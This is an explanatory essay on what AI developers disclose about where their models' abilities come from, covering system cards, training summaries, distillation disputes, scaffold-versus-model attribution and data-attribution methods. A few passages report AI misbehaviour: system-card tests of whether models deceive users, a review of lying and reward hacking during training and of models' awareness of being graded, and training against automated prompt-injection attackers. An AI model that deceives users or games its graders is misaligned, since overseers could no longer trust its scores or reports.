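# What AI Developers Should Disclose to the Public About Where Their Models' Capabilities Come From

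## What AI developers publish about their models

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can write, translate, answer questions, produce computer code and carry out tasks on a computer. It learns these abilities from data, without engineers writing rules for each one. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents with each model they release. These documents describe what the model can do and how the developer tested its safety in much more detail than how the model gained its abilities. An account of how it gained them is called the model's capability provenance. It covers which data and training steps produced a given ability, which earlier models contributed, what tools and computing power the ability depended on, and whether the developer intended it. How much of this the public should get depends partly on how developers build models and partly on what they already publish.

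### How developers make a model

Developers begin with pre-training, in which they collect a very large body of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. The model learns skills such as arithmetic and French in the same process, to the extent that they help it predict tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 could then do sums, unscramble words and use a new word in a sentence after seeing one definition, without further training on any of those tasks.

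Post-training comes next and shapes the model's skills and conduct. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. In another, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) briefly describes how reinforcement learning teaches a reasoning model to work through a long chain of thought before it answers, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes.

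Much of the material for both stages now comes from other models, and developers call it synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated data for Astra. According to the summary, OpenAI also used specialised models, some from third parties, to produce examples for reasoning, coding and other areas where suitable data is scarce. People still write some of the material. For Astra, OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create data that represents real office work.

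Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). It overlaps with the use of synthetic data, but a list of the models that generated the data does not show how much distillation took place. If an older model writes only the practice questions, little of its skill passes to the new model, but if it writes the worked answers, a good deal could.

The last source of a model's capabilities is the scaffold, software added after training that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can do more, or work faster, with a better scaffold. When OpenAI released Astra, it also updated the scaffold of Codex, its coding and computer-use product. OpenAI reported that the two changes together made tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, 1.9 times faster to complete than with the previous model. Buyers cannot tell from this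 figure how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the scaffold.

### The documents a reader will meet

Two proposals from 2018 gave the field its main forms of documentation. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the first, the datasheet, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet on its characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The people who create a dataset write its datasheet, mainly for people who are deciding whether to use the dataset. They answer questions about why it exists, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. They also answer whether the people in the data consented and whether there are tasks for which nobody should use the dataset.

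Gebru and colleagues tested drafts of the datasheet with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread those questions through the other sections. They also caution that a datasheet is not a tool for tracking data provenance or proof of what a dataset contains. Because a datasheet describes an input to a model, readers can use it to see what the model had the chance to learn, but not what it did learn.

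*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that whoever releases a model should write a one- or two-page record to accompany it, called a model card. The card is meant for software developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt the model, policymakers, and people affected by its output. It has nine sections, most of which cover the model's intended uses and its test results, with the results broken down by groups such as age and sex. One section covers training data, though the paper warns that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", for instance because the data is proprietary. In that case, the card should give at least the basic distribution of groups in the data.

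One of the two sample cards in the paper already uses this exception. It describes a program that scores online comments for toxicity, and its entry for training data begins with the word "Proprietary", followed by a sentence on the kinds of forum the comments came from. This omission does little to obscure where the program's ability came from, because its makers trained it on comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The card for a single-purpose program can leave the origin of its ability unstated because readers can infer it from the purpose, but this stops being true once one model does thousands of things that nobody listed in advance. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and they wanted outside audits alongside it.

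System cards grew out of model cards as models became general-purpose. The developer writes one for each major release, and it may run to hundreds of pages. Its readers are safety researchers, regulators, business customers and journalists. Most of it reports tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon, how often it refuses harmful requests, and whether it deceives its users. A general statement about training usually comes near the start.

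The training-content summary, which the EU AI Act requires, is the newest of these documents and the only one completed on an official form. OpenAI's seven-page summary for Astra includes ranges for the amount of data (more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video), the name of OpenAI's web crawler, the collection period, and a statement that OpenAI may train on conversations from products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' settings. Many of the form's questions concern licences, opt-outs and illegal content, so it is more useful to a publisher who wants to know how its work is used than to a customer who wants to know why the model is good at chemistry. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, follows the same form.

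Even so, the form can lead developers to disclose facts about a model's origin that they might not volunteer. Under "model dependencies", OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Five pages later, it names three earlier GPT models that wrote training data for Astra. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the first would underestimate how much Astra depended on earlier models.

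### How disclosure narrowed

Developers used to publish more about their ingredients. The GPT-3 paper of 2020 included the size and shape of eight versions of the model and the full mixture of training data:

| Dataset | Share of training mix | Size in tokens | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages found through links) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
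| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

As the last column shows, OpenAI deliberately sampled the sources it thought better more often, so the model trained on all of Wikipedia more than three times but on less than half of the web pages. OpenAI also admitted in the paper that it had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug left some in and retraining would have cost too much. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of this train-test overlap and marked or dropped the results it might have inflated.

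Other developers published similar information. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, also explains how DeepMind chose the proportions of its training data. The researchers tried seven mixtures of web pages, books, news and a public web dataset, compared how well the resulting models predicted four kinds of text, and published the proportions that worked best. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) gives the number of tokens, weight and number of passes for each named dataset in a table much like OpenAI's.

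Developers in this period did not always release the datasets they named. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI had still not released Books1 or Books2 three years after listing them, so outsiders knew how large these collections were but could not inspect their contents.

The change came with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), that it was trained on public and licensed data, and that post-training used human feedback. It withheld further details of the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of large models. But it planned to share technical details with additional third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value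 of openness.

The same report still contains several facts about where particular abilities came from. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, and OpenAI wrote that it had done no specific training for this or the other exams. It compared the model before and after post-training on the multiple-choice questions, found that the two versions did equally well on average, and concluded that the exam skills came mainly from pre-training. It reported that a minority of the exam problems were in the training data, and it published the lower of the scores with and without those problems. It also disclosed that the pre-training mix included part of the training set of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, which helps readers judge GPT-4's 92% score there. It left out results on another benchmark, BIG-bench, after finding that parts of it had accidentally been included in the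 training data. Outsiders could not check these statements without the data, but each affects how a score should be read, and none reveals enough to reproduce the model.

Later writers have treated the report as an example of openness as well as of secrecy. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits it with setting a precedent for the industry by combining benchmark scores, safety disclosures and plain statements of limitations in one document. The credit is fair, but the precedent covers reporting a model's strengths and weaknesses, not where its capabilities come from.

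### What a 2026 system card holds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a good example of what developers publish. The two names refer to one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card is more than 200 pages long, with chapters on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, safeguards, the model's behaviour when it acts on a computer, its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and its possible welfare, followed by about forty pages of capability results.

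The section on training data and process takes up less than a page. Anthropic describes the data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It says that it removed duplicates and filtered the data, and that its crawler follows website owners' instructions and doesn't access password-protected pages. It also says that post-training aimed to produce an assistant with the values in the company's published constitution, and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. The section doesn't include dataset names, quantities or proportions, the models that generated the synthetic data, the reinforcement learning tasks, or the amount of computing power used. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports that the model has the strongest cyber capabilities of any it has released, but nothing in the training section indicates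 whether anyone set out to produce them.

The card has a second passage on training, a review of about seven pages inside the alignment chapter. It covers misbehaviour during training, such as lying and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading), and the model's awareness of being graded. OpenAI's card for Astra is similarly uneven. It has only one sentence on the data, which mentions diverse datasets and a filter for personal information. But developers can evidently explain where a trait came from when they want credit for it, since OpenAI describes in detail how it made Astra resist malicious instructions. An automated attacker generated hostile prompts for training, and half the prompts in one set of tests came from a different attacker, which was held back from training so that the tests would measure more than familiarity with the first attacker's prompts.

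This brevity about data is now routine. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards with each release, covered the relevant part of the newest one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) under the heading "The Usual Model Training Summary".

Developers occasionally disclose where a capability came from, usually in a single sentence. In its June 2026 card for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that any cyber skill the model shows "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". This addresses whether Anthropic intended to train the skill, which a list of datasets cannot show, though "likely" leaves Anthropic's degree of confidence unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic had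 in fact trained it on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and public test puzzles. The company also replaced its chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set of puzzles that it had not used in training.

One sentence about the source of an ability can change how a reader interprets a result, even when a long table of training data does not. GPT-3's data table gives the size of each of its five datasets to the nearest billion tokens, but it does not show which of them the model learned to add from. GPT-4's report has no such table, yet it includes evidence about where the model's exam skills came from. Asking developers simply to publish more is therefore too imprecise, and it also runs into the objections about competition and safety that OpenAI raised in 2023. The open questions are which facts about the origin of a model's abilities developers should make public,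 and by what standard to choose them.

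## What capability provenance means

Capability provenance is the account of how a model gained a particular ability and whether its developer intended it. Abilities in the same model can have different origins. For example, a model may have learned French from web pages, careful debugging from rewarded practice, and a style of legal drafting from another model's answers. Anyone who asks where an ability came from therefore has to specify the ability and the conditions under which the model shows it.

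The definition includes intention because the same ability can be a training target, an expected by-product or a surprise. Researchers often call an ability emergent when nobody trained for it. Some instead use the word for abilities that appeared sooner or more sharply than the developer predicted, which can include abilities the developer was aiming for.

### How it differs from related information

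Data provenance covers where training data came from, who made it and on what terms the developer obtained it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for fuller system cards, includes lawyers, procurement staff and engineers among the people who need this information. The lawyers and procurement staff check whether data is legal and of good quality, and the engineers check rights, freshness and privacy before they build a model. A developer could answer all their questions without knowing what the model learned from any of the data.

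A model's lineage consists of the earlier models it was built or tuned from, and any models whose outputs it was trained on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for establishing lineage, such as watermarks in a model's parameters or text, and methods for inferring lineage without a watermark. People can circumvent these tools, but the tools often still provide useful evidence. A model's lineage can be public even when its training data is not. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the coding-tool company Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but did not disclose the data it used for further training.

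Complete test results can also be published without naming the model that produced them. SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI agents can fix 500 real bugs from open-source software projects, and its maintainers publish whether each agent fixed each bug. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 leaderboard entries and found that 34 did not disclose which model they used. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a single usable model name for only 61 of 134 entries in an earlier copy of the leaderboard.

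A developer can also disclose part of a model's capability provenance and withhold the rest. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-4's exam skills came mainly from pre-training but kept the data and computing power secret. Even a full account would explain only what a model can do. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying AI agents, argues that an agent's origin and construction cannot prove why it took a particular action.

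### Where an ability can come from

Pre-training data and post-training tasks are the most familiar sources of capability, and their effects are hard to separate. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes giving a smaller model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, then putting all three versions through identical reinforcement learning. The better a version was at predicting code before reinforcement learning, the higher the reward it later earned. Some of the apparent effect of reinforcement learning therefore depended on the earlier pre-training.

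Some researchers go further and argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve given several attempts. If so, the ability came from pre-training, and post-training only made it dependable. Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during training, and concluded that, in its setting, the training also extended the range of problems the model could solve.

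A developer can also give a model an ability by training it on a teacher model's answers. The remaining sources add capability after training, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) divides these additions into three kinds of non-model gain. Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs, so that it can reason for longer or try more often. The paper cites DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Systems gain comes from tools, prompts and scaffolds. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.

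Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's nuclear expertise. The gain is hard to estimate because few people have access to such assets. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computing power would have.

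These gains limit what readers can learn from a document about the model alone. Its test results describe the model with the tools and budget the developer used, and they can go out of date when someone else publishes a better scaffold, even if the model hasn't changed. Goemans and colleagues want developers to ask what someone with given resources could get the model to do within a given time, because the most it could ever do is becoming too hard to determine. They also want detailed model cards that explain the purpose and limits of the developer's tests to companies building on the model. At a minimum, capability provenance therefore requires developers to report the scaffold, the number of attempts and the computing budget next to each ability they describe.

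Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model still limits what a scaffold or extra computing power can achieve, and they concede that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They answer that as widely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous results with modest additions. This is a good reason to look beyond the model, but the model is still a large part of most explanations of where a capability comes from.

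Whether a gain counts as a model or non-model gain also depends on whose perspective is used. Goemans and colleagues count fine-tuning for a narrow use as a systems gain, although it changes the model's parameters. By that definition, Cursor's training of Kimi for programming arguably produced a non-model gain from Moonshot's perspective, although Cursor made its own model through that training.

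### Dividing the credit

Suppose a developer releases a new model together with a new scaffold, and its score on a security test rises from 20 to 60. The developer has also tested the two mixed pairings:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 30 |
| New model | 35 | 60 |

If the developer swaps the model first, the model adds 15 points and the scaffold then adds 25. If it swaps the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 and the model then adds 30. The model's share of the 40-point gain is therefore 15 or 30, and both figures are correct. They differ because the new model and scaffold add 15 and 10 points separately, and the remaining 15 points appear only when both are in place. Statisticians call this extra amount the interaction.

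The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. It gives the model (15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 points and the scaffold (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5. These shares add up to the full 40-point gain and treat both parts alike, which makes the rule a reasonable convention. But no customer who installs the new model will see the score rise by 22.5 points, because the model adds 15 points with the old scaffold and 30 with the new one.

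*Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026), a chemistry paper that uses the same two-by-two design, warns that averages can mislead when the interaction is large. It calls one factor larger regardless of order only if the gap between the average effects is bigger than the interaction. In the security example, the gap is 5 points and the interaction is 15, so the answer depends on the order. The scaffold looks more important if the model is counted first (25 points against 15), and the model looks more important if the scaffold is counted first (30 against 10).

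Readers also need to check how a paper defines "share". *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests AI agents on medical tasks, includes the whole interaction between model and scaffold in the "harness" (scaffold) share of the variation in scores. This is legitimate, but a reader who took that share for the scaffold's effect alone would overestimate the scaffold's effect.

A model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold it runs in. *SWE-Test* (2026) measures how well models find software vulnerabilities, and Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% of its tasks in a neutral scaffold but 16.7% in Moonshot's own. The model made more tool calls in the neutral scaffold, so more activity doesn't explain its higher score in Moonshot's. The comparison covers only two models, though the other also did better in its maker's scaffold. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed between 168 and 317 of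 the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. That is a range of 29.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 among the thirty best entries on the leaderboard.

A scaffold that works well for one model can also work poorly for another. According to Bulut's figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with a scaffold from the software company EPAM. GPT-4o scored only 26% with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others. Because a scaffold's effect varies by model, applying a fixed correction for each scaffold can't turn such results into a ranking of models.

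Studies of whether the model or the scaffold matters more seem to disagree. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold around one model added 11.0 points, while the tested model swaps within a fixed scaffold changed the score by 5.1 to 6.0 points. By contrast, in the part of the SWE-bench leaderboard where several models share several scaffolds, Bulut found that the model accounts for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%.

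The two results are compatible. The SWE-bench entries run from October 2023 to September 2026 and score from 0.4% to 79.2%, and when models differ that much, the model will account for most of the variation. *DeltaScience* compared a few recent models. Bulut's percentages also depend on which entries are included. Across the whole leaderboard, the model's share falls to 53% and the scaffold's rises to 38%, largely because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so the two effects can hardly be separated. He adds that none of these effects is causal, since teams choose their models and scaffolds together.

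A claim that a new model "caused" an ability is incomplete unless the developer states what the model replaced and which scaffold and computing budget stayed the same.

### A model trained on a rival's outputs

In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies extracted billions of tokens from the models, often through intermediaries that hid who was sending the requests.

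The accusation makes three kinds of claim. The agencies say the companies trained on American outputs, which is a claim about model lineage, and that the companies broke terms of use and evaded regional restrictions, which is a claim about data provenance. The agencies also describe distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' development, which is a claim about where their models' capabilities came from. They infer this last claim from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence for it, because a token count doesn't show what kind of material the companies collected or how well their models would have done without it.

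The advisory's details are closer to an account of capabilities, but they are hard to use. For DeepSeek, the agencies list twelve teacher models and nine kinds of skill or function, without matching teachers to skills. They say this distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025 and was used to train DeepSeek's R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating, but they don't specify any.

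China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). It had already said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026). The ministry was objecting to a double standard, which leaves open how much the Chinese models gained. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning addressed the origin of the capabilities more directly, crediting China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology and to open cooperation, but also admitted to not having read the reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). Independent researchers had raised a stronger objection to an earlier US claim about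 Moonshot's Kimi K3. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026).

There is good evidence that distillation is common in China. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in AsiaOne, draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Sources disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the AI gap between the US and China. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers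 called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

As with a model and its scaffold, part of the gain from distillation comes from the combination, because a teacher model's answers help a developer more when it has a strong base model and good engineers. To call distillation the main reason for the Chinese models' performance, one would need to estimate how good they would be with the same engineering but without outputs from American models.

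A teacher model is part of a model's capability provenance whether or not the teacher's owner gave permission. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors. A company that names its teacher model could be admitting a breach of contract, which gives it a reason not to disclose it. Readers also need to know about the teacher to interpret what a capability cost to develop. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

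### A base model the seller did not name

When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it promoted the model as "frontier-level coding intelligence" without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reported that a developer called Fynn discovered the base model within hours by intercepting traffic from Cursor's software and reading the model's identifier. Cursor then confirmed it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. That July, Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) described other American developers building on Chinese open models.

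Cursor's technical report does name Kimi K2.5, and it includes scores for both models:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | not given | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Robinson's "quarter" is a share of computing power, and it would be a poor guide to where Composer 2's abilities came from. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists mostly of isolated bug fixes, the base model, Kimi, could already do most of what Composer 2 does. Cursor's training added 8.6 points if we use Cursor's measurement of Kimi, or 0.7 if we use Moonshot's. It added 25.3 points on CursorBench, which has longer and vaguer tasks. Cursor wrote that benchmark from its own engineers' work and trained Composer 2 in the same scaffold it used for the test, so the comparison favours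 Cursor's training. However, CursorBench may also be closer to what Cursor's customers do.

Naming the base was therefore necessary, but the name alone would have suggested that Cursor had added little. The US agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of the base model K2.5, on data from GPT-4o. If they are right, some of Composer 2's ability may have come from GPT-4o, an American model, through Moonshot's Chinese models.

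Fynn relied on network traffic, which is better evidence than a model's description of itself. *Another Blueprint In The Wall* (2026) collected detailed descriptions that six types of model generated of their own architecture in 60 sessions. Such a description can run to 200 plausible lines and resemble a leak, but the model cannot reliably identify which details are true. Repeated sessions can produce similar answers, which makes them look more credible without confirming them.

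### A score that comes from remembered answers

A model can also score well on a test because its training data contained the answers. Cursor notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding that leading models could reproduce the reference fixes from memory. A developer could trace such a score to the exact web page that contained the fix. But this would be the provenance of the model's ability to recall published fixes, while a customer would take the score as a sign that the model can repair unfamiliar software.

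Capability provenance therefore has to describe where the ability came from, with the score as evidence of that ability. Recall and ability can be hard to separate, since a model might have read a discussion of a bug without seeing the fix, and then worked out the rest. Liu and colleagues tested for leaked answers by checking whether the ten best agents did better on older bugs, and found no detectable effect. However, all 500 bugs were public before developers trained the models behind the strongest agents, so leaks could have helped with both old and new bugs.

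## How far an ability can be traced to its source

A law can only make developers disclose what they know or could find out. Developers have records of the datasets they collected, the tasks they rewarded models for completing, and the older models that generated their training examples. These records show what went into a model, but not which of these sources produced a particular ability. To find out, researchers have to estimate how the model would differ without one of them. The methods for doing this vary widely in cost and reliability.

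### Training again without the data

The most reliable method is to train a second model in the same way but without the data in question. If the second model lacks the ability, then the ability depended on that data, at least in combination with the rest of the training data. This is expensive because every question requires another training run. A developer with ten kinds of data would need ten extra runs to leave out each kind once, and about a thousand to try every combination. Combinations matter because a model may be able to learn the same skill from either of two datasets, so removing only one would leave the skill intact.

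*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this method on models with 6.9 billion parameters, when similar open studies had stayed below 2 billion. It tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, which came to 8.4% of the pre-training documents. The researchers trained models on 550 billion tokens with and without the filter. On the harder form of a biology quiz, where the model can't compare the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores in other subjects did not drop noticeably. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, which suggests that the knowledge was missing and not just suppressed.

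The filtered models could still answer the questions when given a passage that contained the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them, and the experiment doesn't show where that ability came from. The result also depended on the researchers dropping questions that other models could guess from the options alone, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice quiz.

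Filtering takes little computing power. The most demanding filter, a small program that reviewed the flagged documents, used 0.83% as much as training did. Training an unfiltered model for comparison takes much more, but without one, a developer that knows what it removed can't tell what difference the removal made.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered both single tokens and whole documents from training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. They filtered single tokens partly because models can learn from fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2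 learned basic French from phrases quoted in English pages, so an accurate description of its data as English text would not have revealed the source of its French.

Some abilities survive when developers filter related material out of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study in which filtering had no useful effect on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, and suggests that the details of the filter matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. In one grammar experiment, researchers removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from the training data, but models still learned to accept such phrases because related constructions remained.

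A developer can also compare copies of the model saved at different stages of training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's exam skills. This needs no new training run, but it traces an ability only to a stage of training, not to particular data.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions estimate what would happen if a developer removed one training example and trained the model again. The score for training example z and model output q is:

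I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient, ∇L(z), lists how the loss on z would change if each parameter changed slightly, and ∇L(q) is the same list for the output. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to parameter changes that would sharply raise that loss. A positive score means that the example made the output more likely.

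Suppose a model has a single parameter. If the two gradients are 2 and 3 and the curvature is 6, the score is 2 × 3 / 6 = 1. Removing z from a training set of 1,000 examples would then raise the loss on q by about 1/1,000. If z's gradient were −3 instead of 3, removing it would lower the loss by the same amount.

For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) lists further problems. Random differences between training runs can outweigh the effect of one example, and examining examples one at a time can miss their combined effect. If a thousand pages state the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even though the model learned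 the fact from those pages.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The AI assistant whose answers it examined ran on a larger model, and the researchers weren't sure their conclusions applied to it. They also studied only pre-training, so the influence scores could help explain why the model could produce a response, but not why the finished assistant gave it.

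Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores against retraining. They trained one model with all the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact and one without them, and confirmed that the model needed those sentences to learn it. Then they tested whether three versions of the influence method ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the pattern or fact, and how often they did varied with the method, the model's size and the type of question. The models were small, in the style of GPT-2, and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens.

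Results for factual questions have been weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effects of changing the data.

A newer method, *MAGIC* (2025), predicts the effect of changing the training data almost exactly by standard measures. It works back through the whole training run to calculate how an output would change if each example had counted slightly more or less, and it doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) carried out this kind of calculation for models with up to 2 billion parameters. The calculation has to be repeated for every output, though *Data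 Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to handle many outputs at once. For now, the method can support careful answers to a few questions about a small model, but not an account of everything a frontier model can do.

Text matching is simpler and much faster. OLMoTrace, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training data for word-for-word matches with a model's output and returns them within seconds. It works for the institute's own models because their training data is public. BM25, an older search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the output and gives more weight to rare words. In one comparison reported by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 was better than TrackStar, a leading influence method, at finding documents that stated a given fact. But a match shows only that the model had the chance to learn from a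 text, not that it needed the text, and the search can miss reworded sources.

Because the methods disagree, a developer could run several and publish the most flattering result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could do this even after other methods had given negative results. A developer that publishes an attribution should therefore name every method it tried.

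### Abilities that appear suddenly

"Emergent" can mean that nobody trained the model for an ability, or that the ability appeared sooner or more sharply than predicted. Developers can check the first in their training records, but they can show the second only if they wrote the prediction down beforehand.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule, because tests that give credit only for a perfect answer can make steady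 improvement look sudden.

Consider a task with ten steps, all of which have to be right. If errors are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy on each step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

When a task has many steps, a developer that tracks only complete successes sees almost no improvement while the accuracy of each step rises from 50% to 70%, then sees a sudden jump as it rises further. A developer that also records the accuracy of each step can anticipate the jump, though the jump still matters to anyone affected by the finished task.

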